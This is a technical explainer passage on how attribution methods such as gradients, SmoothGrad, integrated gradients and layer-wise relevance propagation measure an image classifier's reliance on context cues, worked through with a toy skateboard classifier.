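# How local explanations attribute image classifier predictions to objects and their context

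## Context cues in images and what a local explanation is

An image classifier is a program that takes in the pixels of a picture and gives a score to each class on a fixed list, such as "skateboard", "train" or "cow". The class with the highest score is usually its answer. A neural network learns the rule that links pixels to classes from large collections of labelled photographs, and an ordinary label doesn't show which part of the photograph it refers to. The network may therefore learn to recognise skateboards partly by the people who ride them, or trains partly by the tracks.

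A context cue is anything outside the labelled object that changes the classifier's score for that object's class, such as the background, another object, a person or a watermark. Local explanation methods are meant to estimate how much such cues contributed to the prediction for one image. Two classifiers can both label a photograph correctly while relying on different parts of it, and the difference may only become apparent later, when the object appears in different surroundings.

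### From pixels to class scores

A typical network passes the image through many layers, each of which computes new features from the output of the layer before. A pooling step then condenses each feature, over all positions in the picture, into a single number. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, write the last step as a weighted sum. For one class, leaving out a constant,

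S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the x's are the pooled features and the w's are that class's own weights. S is the class score, or logit. A further function turns scores into probabilities. If each picture has exactly one label, this is usually the softmax, which makes the probabilities of all classes add up to 1. If a picture can have several labels at once, each class gets its own yes-or-no probability from a sigmoid function.

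Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty for wrong answers. When a picture can have several labels, the usual penalty for each label is −[t log q + (1 − t) log(1 − q)], where q is the label's predicted probability and t is 1 if the picture carries the label and 0 if it does not. The derivative with respect to the weight of feature i is (q − t)xᵢ, where xᵢ is how active the feature is. In a picture labelled "skateboard", q − t is negative, so the training step raises the weight of every active feature in proportion to xᵢ. The derivative does not depend on where the feature is in the picture, so the step raises the weights of features that respond to a pair of legs as well as those that respond to wheels.

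Photographs without a skateboard have the opposite effect. Most people in photographs are not skateboarding, so a general "person" feature will lose much of the weight it gained, while a feature for a crouching figure with outstretched arms would presumably keep more. Roughly, a feature gets a positive weight if it helps separate the labelled pictures from the rest, given the other features available.

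Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a three-layer network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes swapped places, because it had learned their positions. At least three rules, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (moons were smaller), fitted the training images equally well, and nothing in the images marked shape as the intended rule. A test set drawn from the same source could not show which one the network had learned.

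Newer systems compute class scores differently. CLIP, a model that learns from pairs of images and captions, converts an image into one list of numbers and a phrase such as "a photo of a train" into another. The class score measures how well the two lists align. Training increases the alignment of matching pairs and reduces that of mismatched pairs, so CLIP can learn to associate a word with whatever tends to appear alongside it in captioned photographs. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) traces CLIP's co-occurrence bias to this training objective and reports that the class score does not fall to zero even for images that contain only background.

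### Kinds of context

Background is the simplest kind of context cue. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that fail to recognize a cow on a beach, and others that report grazing sheep in an empty green landscape. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) averaged CLIP's predictions over all images with the same type of background. The most frequent predictions for rocky shores were water ouzel (a bird of fast streams) and hermit crab. The same analysis suggests that CLIP relies too heavily on railway tracks to identify trains, probably because the two appear together so often in its training images.

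Other objects are a second source of cues, such as a monitor next to a keyboard or an oven next to a microwave. The line between object and background depends partly on who labelled the images. COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, has outlines for 80 kinds of object and leaves roads as unlabelled background. Its extension, COCO-Stuff, adds labels to the same photographs for 91 classes of "stuff", including road.

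People are treated as a separate cue because they hold, wear or ride many of the things that classifiers have to name. Artefacts are marks left by the making of the picture, such as a watermark or a stamp. Geirhos and colleagues retell a medical case in which a network for detecting pneumonia had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the X-ray. By combining this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital, the network made reasonably good predictions despite having learned very little about the disease.

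A spurious cue, like the metal token, predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means and may fail elsewhere. Other context can help identify an object. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) shows a dog that viewers can hardly identify without its owners in the picture. It also shows a case where context is misleading, a cheetah whose snowy surroundings suggest a snow leopard.

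A different division, by type of information, comes from psychology. Irving Biederman and colleagues proposed in 1982 that five relations tie an object to its surroundings: interposition (it blocks the view of what is behind it), support (it rests on something), probability, position and familiar size. Galleguillos and Belongie (2010), in *Context based object categorization*, group the contextual features in computer vision under the last three:

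- Semantic context is the likelihood of finding an object in some scenes, or with some other objects, and not others.
- Spatial context is the likelihood of finding it in some positions relative to other objects and not others.
- Scale context is the limited range of sizes it can have relative to other objects.

Their illustration is a photograph of an aeroplane with trees, sky and grass. An idealised recogniser cuts the picture into segments and labels each by its looks alone, making several mistakes. Knowing which objects occur together corrects the aeroplane's label, and knowing that sky lies above grass corrects the labels of the sky and grass. Knowing that plants are small compared with the other things in the scene changes the label "plant" to "tree".

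*Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025) adds further types, including temporal context, which mostly concerns video, and spectral context, which matters mainly for satellite and similar images. Some of the definitions it collects are also wider and count the object's own parts and texture as local context. The narrower usage is more convenient for attribution questions, because they are about the split between the object and everything else. A context cue also has to change the score, so a clearly visible monitor that doesn't affect the score for "keyboard" is context but not a cue.

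### How often objects and people appear together

Of the three types, semantic context is the easiest to count. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, took each kind of object in COCO and computed the fraction of its images that also contain a second kind:

NC(i, j) = (images with both i and j) / (images with i)

For skateboards, surfboards, tennis rackets and handbags, at least 90% of the images containing the object also contain a person. The measure is asymmetric, since many images of people contain no skateboard.

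Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, set out to reproduce the experiments of Singh and colleagues and published the underlying counts for several objects. The counts come from 82,783 COCO training images, and the last column is calculated from them by division.

| Object | Images with a person | Images without | Share with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis racket | 2,336 | 24 | 99.0% |
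| Baseball glove | 1,834 | 19 | 99.0% |
| Skis | 2,180 | 29 | 98.7% |
| Skateboard | 2,473 | 38 | 98.5% |
| Handbag | 4,380 | 411 | 91.4% |
| Wine glass | 1,151 | 583 | 66.4% |

A network trained on these pictures has 38 examples from which to learn what a skateboard looks like without a person nearby. The test images are similarly skewed, with 1,068 showing a skateboard with a person and 24 showing one without. A classifier that missed all 24 would get only about 2% of the skateboard images wrong, and its overall accuracy would barely drop.

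The fractions overstate the tie a little, because people are so common in COCO that many objects would share pictures with them by chance. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, correct for this with normalised pointwise mutual information, which is log[P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))] divided by −log P(i, j), where P is the proportion of images that contain the object or the pair. The result is 0 if the two objects occur independently, approaches 1 if they always occur together, and is negative if they occur together less often than chance would predict. Toaster and microwave score high, toaster and car score low, and toaster and giraffe never appear together in COCO.

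Neither measure involves a classifier, so neither can show how much a given classifier relies on the person. Singh and colleagues therefore took the ratio of the average probability that a trained network gives an object with its usual companion to the average without it. For skateboards and people, the ratio was 7.36. Kim and colleagues repeated the method on the same data and got 3.41 for skateboards, and 1.26 for tennis rackets compared with the original 4.15. Some of the difference may be noise, since Kim and colleagues used a fifth of the training images, which would leave only about five tennis rackets without a person. Still, it would be rash to infer a network's reliance on people from the co-occurrence table alone.

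### Object without context, context without object

A classifier's reliance on context is hard to see in ordinary photographs because objects and their context appear together. Shetty and colleagues built their tests around two unusual situations that separate them. In the object-without-context case, a classifier that depends on monitors to recognize keyboards may miss a keyboard on a desk with no monitor nearby. In the context-without-object case, the same classifier may report a keyboard when only the monitor is present. Researchers can create both cases by digitally removing objects from photographs.

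Gairola and colleagues studied an effect related to the first case in current models. They compared how well models recognise objects in typical pairings (a skateboard with a person) and in unusual ones (a skateboard with a cat). Across five model families, the gap ranged from 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points. It was smaller in larger models but did not disappear, and more pretraining data did not reduce it.

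When different photographs are compared, the effect of context can be mixed up with other differences, such as viewpoint. Singh and colleagues point out that COCO's skateboards with riders tend to appear from similar viewpoints, while the lone ones vary more. A drop in accuracy on lone skateboards could come partly from the unusual angles as well as from the missing person. Gairola and colleagues reduced this problem by adding synthetic scenes in which they could choose the objects and the layout. But an accuracy gap averaged over many pictures doesn't show how context affected the prediction for any one of them.

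### Explaining one prediction

A local explanation accounts for a model's prediction on one image rather than its behaviour in general. The most common form is an attribution map, which gives each pixel or region a number for its contribution to one class score. Positive numbers mark evidence for the class, and some methods also use negative numbers to mark evidence against it. The map usually appears as a coloured overlay on the image.

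Measuring how much of a map's attribution falls on context requires an object mask, which is the set of pixels that belong to the labelled object, drawn by hand or by a segmentation program. The context share is the fraction of the map's total attribution that falls outside the mask. This fraction can be negative if the map has negative values. For example, if the attribution is +4 inside the mask and −1 outside, the total is 3 and the context share is −1/3. Anyone who reports a context share should therefore also state how they treated negative values.

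Many methods also need a baseline, the content used to represent a missing pixel or region. A photograph has no natural blank, so removing the rider means filling the space with something else, such as a black patch, a blur or generated pavement. The network responds to this substitute as it would to any other image content.

A map always concerns one chosen class. Each class has its own weights, so the same legs can count for "skateboard" and against "surfboard", and a map of "what the network looked at" has no definite meaning without a chosen class. The map can also depend on which other classes the model has to distinguish. Tomaszewska and Biecek (2024), in *Position*, give the example of rollerblades, which are shoes with wheels. The wheels are enough to tell rollerblades from shoes, so if that is the model's only task, a map will probably highlight them. If the model has to tell rollerblades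 from cats, one would expect the map to highlight both the shoes and the wheels.

A softmax probability depends on the scores of all the classes, so explaining it instead of a single score also takes the rival classes into account. Suppose the only classes are "skateboard" and "surfboard", with scores of 4 and 2, which gives "skateboard" a probability of 88%. If adding a person to the image changes both scores to 5, the skateboard score rises by 1 but the skateboard probability falls to 50%. Whether the person counts as evidence for or against "skateboard" depends on whether the map explains the score or the probability.

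Maps also represent some kinds of context poorly. Tomaszewska and Biecek mention a photograph of a silver hoop that could be a ring or a bracelet until something of known size appears beside it. If that object is a hand, a map can highlight it but cannot show that it was used to judge the hoop's size. They make the same criticism about spatial relations, where two pictures of the same objects in different arrangements can produce the same highlights.

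### A toy skateboard classifier

It helps to have a classifier small enough to know completely. Let b be 1 if the picture contains evidence of a board and 0 if it does not, and let p be the same for a person. The skateboard score is

S = 4b + 3p − 2bp

which gives four possible cases:

| Board (b) | Person (p) | Skateboard score (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |

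The second row is the object without its context, and the third is the context without its object. The last term makes the two kinds of evidence overlap, so a board alone scores 4 and a person alone scores 3, but together they score 5 instead of 7. Something similar is plausible in a real network, where a rider would add less to the score once the board is clearly visible.

Real images are harder because b and p are spread over thousands of pixels, and setting p to 0 requires choosing a baseline to replace its pixels. In the toy model, "absent" simply means 0. So when two methods disagree about the toy model, the cause cannot be missing knowledge of the model or a badly chosen baseline.

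The ordinary photograph shows a person riding a board, and the classifier gives it a score of 5. How much of that score is due to the person?

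## Gradient sensitivity and its extensions

One way to answer is to change p slightly and see how far the score moves. The partial derivative of S with respect to p is the rate of that movement, and the gradient is the list of partial derivatives for all the inputs. In the toy classifier they are

∂S/∂b = 4 − 2p and ∂S/∂p = 3 − 2b

so at b = p = 1 the gradient is 2 for the board and 1 for the person. A real network has pixels in place of b and p. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, can carry them all the way back to the image, and one backward pass gives the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel.

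### How to make a sensitivity map

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed explaining single predictions with the gradient of a class's probability, which gives the direction to move a data point to change its label. For a classifier of iris flowers, the gradients showed that *Iris setosa* differed from *Iris versicolor* mainly in having smaller petals, while *Iris virginica* had larger ones.

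Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep image classifiers. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a class and compute its score S for the photograph.
2. Backpropagate from S to the image, which gives a derivative for each colour value of each pixel.
3. Take absolute values and keep the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel.
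4. Display the result as brightness.

In a linear classifier, the score S is a weighted sum of pixel values, so pixels with large weights are important. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one photograph, and the gradient gives that function's weights. A bright pixel in the saliency map is therefore one where a small change would move the score a lot.

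Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object. To check, they started a colour-based segmentation from the brightest 5% of each map and entered the resulting boxes in a 2013 object-localisation contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose method learned from location labels. That is a respectable result for a network trained without such labels, so the maps carry information about where objects are. But the contest's scoring counts every highlight off the object as a mistake, including any that reflect real reliance on context.

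### What a bright region means

A gradient describes which small changes would alter the score, not what produced it. Suppose the toy classifier also subtracts 6w from the skateboard score, where w represents evidence of water, because water suggests a surfboard. The photograph contains no water, so w = 0 and the score is still 5. The derivative with respect to w is nevertheless −6, three times the magnitude of the board's derivative. A map of absolute gradient values would be brightest wherever water could appear, although nothing there contributed to the prediction.

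So a person or a stretch of background that is bright in the saliency map may have supported the class, counted against it, or only had the potential to do either. Brightness alone does not distinguish these cases.

Keeping the signs is of limited help, because the sign of a pixel's derivative only shows whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the class score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one, though both are evidence for "ball". They found that absolute values gave clearer saliency maps for ordinary photographs, while signed values made sense for handwritten digits, which are always white.

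### Saturation

The opposite failure also happens: a region can matter a great deal and have almost no gradient. If the toy score passes through a sigmoid, as in a classifier that allows several labels per picture, the probability of "skateboard" is

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−S))

and the slope of this curve is q(1 − q). At S = 5, q is 0.993 and the slope is about 0.007. Multiplying by the earlier gradients gives 0.013 for the board and 0.007 for the person, so both nearly vanish. Yet removing both cues would bring the score down to 0 and the probability from 0.993 to 0.5. The curve has flattened out, or saturated, and a small step in any direction stays on the flat part.

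Baehrens and colleagues had already encountered this problem. The class probability can reach its maximum at the centre of a cluster of points, where the gradient is then zero. They suggested using second derivatives, which show which inputs matter but not which direction to move them. Second derivatives also fail if the function is completely flat.

Explaining the class score instead of the probability avoids saturation in the final sigmoid, but a network can also saturate internally. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the standard example. It uses a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only input and therefore responsible for the whole change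 in output.

### Score or probability

Saturation is one reason to be careful about which output a map explains. Another is the softmax, which, as noted earlier, brings in the rival classes. For class c, with P for the probabilities and S for the scores, the derivative is

∂P_c/∂xᵢ = P_c × (∂S_c/∂xᵢ − Σₖ Pₖ ∂Sₖ/∂xᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the classes. In the earlier example with scores of 4 and 2, suppose the person feature has a gradient of 1 for "skateboard" and 3 for "surfboard". The derivative of the skateboard probability is then 0.88 × (1 − 1.24), or about −0.21, although the person raises the skateboard score.

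Baehrens and colleagues differentiated class probabilities, while Simonyan and colleagues differentiated class scores. Simonyan and colleagues explained their preference in a related experiment, where they generated images to represent a class and noted that an optimiser can raise a class's probability just by pushing the other classes down. Both choices are legitimate for studying context, but they answer different questions. Differentiating the score shows whether the person in an image supports "skateboard" at all, while differentiating the probability shows whether the person supports it over the alternatives.

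### Gradient times input

A simple step from sensitivity towards contribution is to multiply each derivative by the value of the input:

Aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

Multiplying the derivative by the input is exactly right for a linear classifier without a constant term, because the weight times the pixel value is what the pixel adds to the score. It also fixes the water example, since 0 × (−6) = 0. In the ordinary toy photograph, both inputs are 1, so the products are still 2 and 1, which add up to 3 and leave 2 points of the score unexplained. The multiplication also doesn't fix saturation, because a derivative near zero still gives a product near zero.

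Smilkov and colleagues point out a stranger side effect for images, which is that black pixels can never appear on the map if black has the value 0. If a classifier correctly recognised a black ball on a white background, the ball would be missing from its map. Similarly, a black skateboard would receive no attribution, and anything the map showed would be context. The colour that disappears depends on how the network encodes images. Many networks, including the one that Simonyan and colleagues trained, take pixel values with an average subtracted, so an average colour disappears instead.

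The product also looks sharper than the raw gradient, and some of that sharpness comes from the photograph. A black-and-white edge in the photograph can produce an edge on the map even where the gradient has none.

### Noise and SmoothGrad

Raw gradient maps of photographs are speckled, with bright pixels scattered over both the object and the background. The network may really depend on those pixels, but Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that the speckles appear because the derivative fluctuates sharply with very small changes to the image. They gradually changed an image into a second version that a person could not tell from the first, and plotted the derivative for one pixel along the way. The derivative changed considerably, although the network classified every image on the path correctly.

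Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of many noisy copies:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + εⱼ), for j = 1 to n

Here M is the ordinary sensitivity map and each εⱼ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Good values of σ were around 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and using more than about 50 noisy copies hardly changed the resulting map. Baehrens and colleagues had similarly proposed averaging the gradients in a small window around a data point to reduce the effect of outliers.

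SmoothGrad gives a better estimate of local sensitivity but still measures only sensitivity. The toy model's gradients, 4 − 2p and 3 − 2b, are linear, so zero-mean noise averages out and the average gradients remain 2 and 1.

The evidence for the method was also mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 randomly chosen images and judged, among other things, whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. This is a reasonable test of how tidy the highlights look, but a poor one for studying context, because a method that hid a network's real use of the background would do well on it. *AdaptGrad* (2024) found a further defect: the added noise pushes some pixels outside the valid range of values, and these samples introduce noise of their own, in a proportion the paper puts as high as 12.6%.

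Noise is a bigger problem for measuring the context share than for viewing the map. If a skateboard covers a tenth of a photograph and the map is pure noise, about 90% of the absolute attribution falls on context, regardless of what the classifier relied on. Noise contributes part of the context share in any speckled map, and that part grows as the object gets smaller.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by measuring the gradient along a whole path, from a baseline image to the photograph, instead of only at the end. With x for the photograph and x′ for the baseline, the attribution of pixel i is

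IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the baseline turns into the photograph. The integral is the average of the derivative along the way, and the factor in front is the change in the pixel's value from baseline to photograph. A computer approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of the integral.

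For the toy classifier, the natural baseline is the empty image, with b = p = 0. Along the path both inputs equal α, so the derivatives are 4 − 2α for the board and 3 − 2α for the person. Their averages are 3 and 2, which sum to the score of 5. In general, the attributions sum to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. This makes the denominator of the context share meaningful, because it is the difference between two model outputs. Here the person's share is 2/5.

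The method also works with the sigmoid. Integrating the gradient of the probability along the same path gives about 0.287 for the board and 0.206 for the person. These add up to 0.493, the full rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.993, which the gradient at the photograph did not capture.

The numbers hide something, though. The overlap term in the toy score, −2bp, belongs to the board and the person jointly. Integrated gradients split it evenly, turning 4 and 3 into 3 and 2, and nothing in the result reveals that there was an overlap. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs. The split also depends on the path. Adding the board first and then the person would give 4 and 1, and the reverse order 2 and 3. (Averaging over all the orders gives Shapley values, another way to divide credit.)

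The argument for the straight path is axiomatic. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that, among single-path methods, only the one that follows a straight line always gives equal credit to two inputs that play identical roles. Later work found counterexamples to some of the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) responded in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* with four new sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of methods. Such results help in choosing a method once there is a baseline, but not in choosing the baseline itself.

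### The choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a near-zero score and no signal, and they use a black image for object recognition. They concede that a random-noise image would also qualify. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so the black skateboard again receives no attribution.

Another possible baseline is the same photograph with the rider digitally removed. The board's pixels are then identical in both images and receive no attribution, while the rider receives the remaining difference of 5 − 4 = 1. This attribution measures what the rider added to a picture that already had a board. The table lists the results for the toy photograph.

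| Method | Board | Person | Sum | Person's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input or SmoothGrad | 2 | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| Integrated gradients from an empty image | 3 | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| Integrated gradients from a board without a person | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Integrated gradients from a person without a board | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |

Every row is a correct calculation for the same classifier and photograph. The choice of baseline alone can produce a context share of 0% or 100%, so I would not compare shares across studies that used different baselines.

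### Randomisation tests

Real networks can't be checked by hand as the toy model can. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed that, at a minimum, a map that explains a model should change when the model does. The paper tested this in two ways.

The model-randomisation test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output towards the input, and compares the new map with the original at each stage. The data-randomisation test trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

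Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed the model test because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. These maps are crisp and attractive, but they closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a junco, a small bird, was still visible in the map after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also stayed similar, but with signs included, the correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the surviving outline to the multiplication by the input, which reproduces the image's structure in the map.

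Integrated-gradients maps can mislead viewers about whether a classifier relies on context. A rider with a strong outline against a pale sky may stand out on the map because of the contrast, and a viewer who already suspects the classifier of relying on riders will find the map convincing.

### Disputes over the tests

Critics have raised several objections to the tests, though they do not dispute that an explanation should depend on the model. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected to the choice of images. If an image contains a single centred object, the maps of a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it, and this similarity is not evidence for or against the method.

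They therefore built pictures from pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, in which only the object from the first of two groups determined the label. The network's gradient maps highlighted both halves before training on this task and only the espresso afterwards. Guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient. This suggests that gradients can leave out an irrelevant neighbour. But the baboon was irrelevant by design, and a harder case is context that helps the classifier, such as a person who helps it recognise a skateboard. The published evidence consists of example maps from a network with a test accuracy of about 77%.

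Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticized how these checks are scored in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. One common measure of similarity between two maps depends on their covariance, which is about zero for two maps of random noise. A useless, noisy method would therefore get an excellent score, and part of the plain gradient's success on these checks may come from the noise in its maps.

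They also argued that a good map should stay partly the same when only some layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above them cannot make the lake relevant, and a faithful map will leave it dark before and after. In a network with skip connections, randomising one layer may barely change the class scores.

When they blurred image regions in the order given by each map, guided backpropagation and relevance propagation (a method that passes the score back layer by layer) predicted the change in the output substantially better than plain or integrated gradients. This shows that the two kinds of test measure different things, but I don't read it as a reversal of the ranking, because several of these critics had themselves worked on relevance propagation and blurring has its own problems.

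Studies disagree less about integrated gradients than the mixed verdict suggests. Binder and colleagues cite an earlier reply in which the method passes the randomisation test when the attributions keep their signs, which fits the original correlations. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that methods which leave the backpropagated gradients unmodified respond to randomisation. Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the weights. Tests with planted cues are needed to determine whether a context share of 40% should have been 20%.

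### Newer models

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and combine information across them, but their class scores are still differentiable, so the formulas above apply unchanged. Only experiments can show whether the resulting maps are equally noisy or equally faithful.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the model-randomisation test on HiT, a vision transformer designed to be interpretable patch by patch. Randomising HiT's weights changed its maps a great deal. Because this result covers only the maps of one purpose-built model, it doesn't settle how pixel gradients behave in ordinary vision transformers.

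Gradient-based maps have also become a training tool. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) aims to train a classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds without relying on water or land in the background. The method computes a map from CLIP for a general prompt such as "a bird" and penalises the classifier when its own map for the specific label differs from CLIP's. The resulting classifiers performed better when birds appeared against unfamiliar backgrounds. This suggests that the maps contain usable information about context, though other components of the method may explain some of the improvement.

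### Adding up attribution inside a box

In *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) used integrated gradients to measure how much EfficientDet-D4, an object detector that draws boxes around objects and names them, relies on context. For 1,000 randomly sampled images, they computed integrated gradients from the class output for the highest-scoring box back to the pixels, then divided the attribution inside the box by the total. If an image contained two people, they attributed each detection separately. For most classes, more than half of the attribution fell inside the box, and they concluded that the detector made little use of the surroundings.

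One minus their fraction is close to a context share but understates it. A box around a skateboard also contains pavement and probably the rider's shoes, all of which count as object here. The results are per class, with no overall percentage, and the description of the experiment doesn't specify the baseline or how negative values were treated. The signs could matter because positive and negative contributions can cancel. If a rider outside the box contributes +3 and a patch of water −3, the fraction inside the box is 100% even though both influenced the prediction.

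The finding also concerns a detector, which is trained on the position and size of every object. An image classifier is trained only on labels, so its training does less to confine it to the object. For classifiers, Sundararajan and colleagues caution against treating attribution outside a bounding box as an error of the method. Their map for a cabbage butterfly highlighted part of the leaf it was sitting on, and the leaf may well have contributed to the prediction.

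## Layer-wise relevance propagation and relevance outside the object

Integrated gradients needs a baseline image and many passes through the network to produce attributions that add up to the change in score. Layer-wise relevance propagation is designed to produce a similar sum with one backward pass and no baseline. It divides the class score at the output among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's portion among the units below that, and so on down to the pixels. The portion that a unit or pixel receives is its relevance.

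Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, built the method around a conservation requirement, which is that the relevance in every layer adds up to the same total:

S = Σ R (last hidden layer) = … = Σ R (first hidden layer) = Σ R (pixels)

If this holds, the pixel values within any region can be added up to give that region's portion of the class score.

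### Passing the score down a layer

A unit k in a network adds up contributions from the units below it. The contribution of unit i is zᵢₖ = aᵢwᵢₖ, its activation times the weight of the connection. The basic propagation rule divides the relevance of k in proportion to these contributions:

Rᵢ = Σₖ (zᵢₖ / zₖ) Rₖ

where zₖ is the sum of all the contributions to k. A unit that supplied 60% of the sum receives 60% of the relevance.

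A small network can implement the toy skateboard classifier with three features: board (b), person (p) and an overlap feature, ReLU(b + p − 1), which is 1 only when both are present. The score is 4 × board + 3 × person − 2 × overlap, which gives the same four scores as before. In the ordinary photograph, all three features equal 1, so they contribute 4, 3 and −2 to the score of 5, and the basic rule assigns them these amounts. One layer down, the rule splits the overlap feature's −2 equally between its two inputs, which leaves the board with 4 − 1 = 3 and the person with 3 − 1 = 2.

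These are the values that integrated gradients gave from an empty image. The agreement depends on ignoring the constant −1 inside the overlap feature. If the constant took its proportional share, it would keep 2 points, and the board would get 2 and the person 1, the same as with gradient times input.

Conservation alone does not make an explanation meaningful. Dividing the 5 points in proportion to the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign, would give the three features 2.22, 1.67 and 1.11. These still sum to 5, but the overlap feature appears to support "skateboard" even though it lowered the score. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind and define relevance propagation as a set of constraints that many different formulas can satisfy.

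### The epsilon and alpha-beta rules

The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a hidden unit receives 4, 3 and −6.9, the sum is 0.1, and the rule multiplies the unit's relevance by 40, 30 and −69. The epsilon rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero:

Rᵢ = Σₖ zᵢₖ / (zₖ + ε · sign(zₖ)) × Rₖ

The alpha-beta rule instead handles positive and negative contributions separately:

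Rᵢ = Σₖ (α · zᵢₖ⁺ / zₖ⁺ − β · zᵢₖ⁻ / zₖ⁻) × Rₖ

Here zᵢₖ⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and 0 otherwise, zₖ⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions, and the terms with a superscript minus are their negative counterparts. When both kinds are present, the total stays the same if α − β = 1. The table shows the results of applying each rule to the output of the toy network and then the basic rule to the layer below.

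| Rule at the output | Board feature | Person feature | Overlap feature | Total | Person's final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4 | 3 | −2 | 5 | 40% |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 3.33 | 2.50 | −1.67 | 4.17 | 40% |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 5.71 | 4.29 | −5 | 5 | 36% |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 2.86 | 2.14 | 0 | 5 | 43% |

The epsilon rule loses 0.83 points, so it conserves relevance only approximately. With α = 2 and β = 1, the positive and negative evidence both grow, and with β = 0 the negative evidence disappears. Researchers also mix rules within one network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for example, used the epsilon rule in the final classification layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. A context share from relevance propagation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing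 which rules produced it.

### A share of the score and a sensitivity

Relevance and sensitivity differ most clearly when something is absent. In the earlier example, the basic rule assigns no relevance to the absent water, even though its derivative is large. Gradient times input gives the same result.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports the same difference in a network that plays the video game Breakout. Relevance was concentrated on the ball, while the gradient was larger in the area around it, where moving the ball would have changed the network's output most. The game's black background required a special rule in the first layer, because black pixels would otherwise receive no relevance, like the black skateboard earlier.

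An object's share of the score can also differ from how much the score falls when the object is removed. In the toy photograph, the person has a relevance of 2, but removing the person lowers the score by only 1.

### Two classifiers on Pascal VOC

In a second paper, *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) used relevance propagation to measure how much two classifiers depended on context. They tested both on Pascal VOC 2007, a public collection of photographs with labels and bounding boxes for 20 classes.

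The older type of classifier used Fisher vectors. It computes edge patterns in small patches across the image, summarises how they deviate from a fixed set of typical patterns, and feeds the summary to a separate linear classifier for each class. The other was a convolutional network that was first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, and then fine-tuned on Pascal VOC 2012. The researchers trained it on large crops of each image instead of patches cut around the objects, so that it could learn from context.

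As a first check on the Fisher maps, the researchers replaced image regions with noise, starting with the most relevant. The class score fell faster than when they replaced regions in random order. This test is easy to pass, but a map that failed it would be useless for measuring context.

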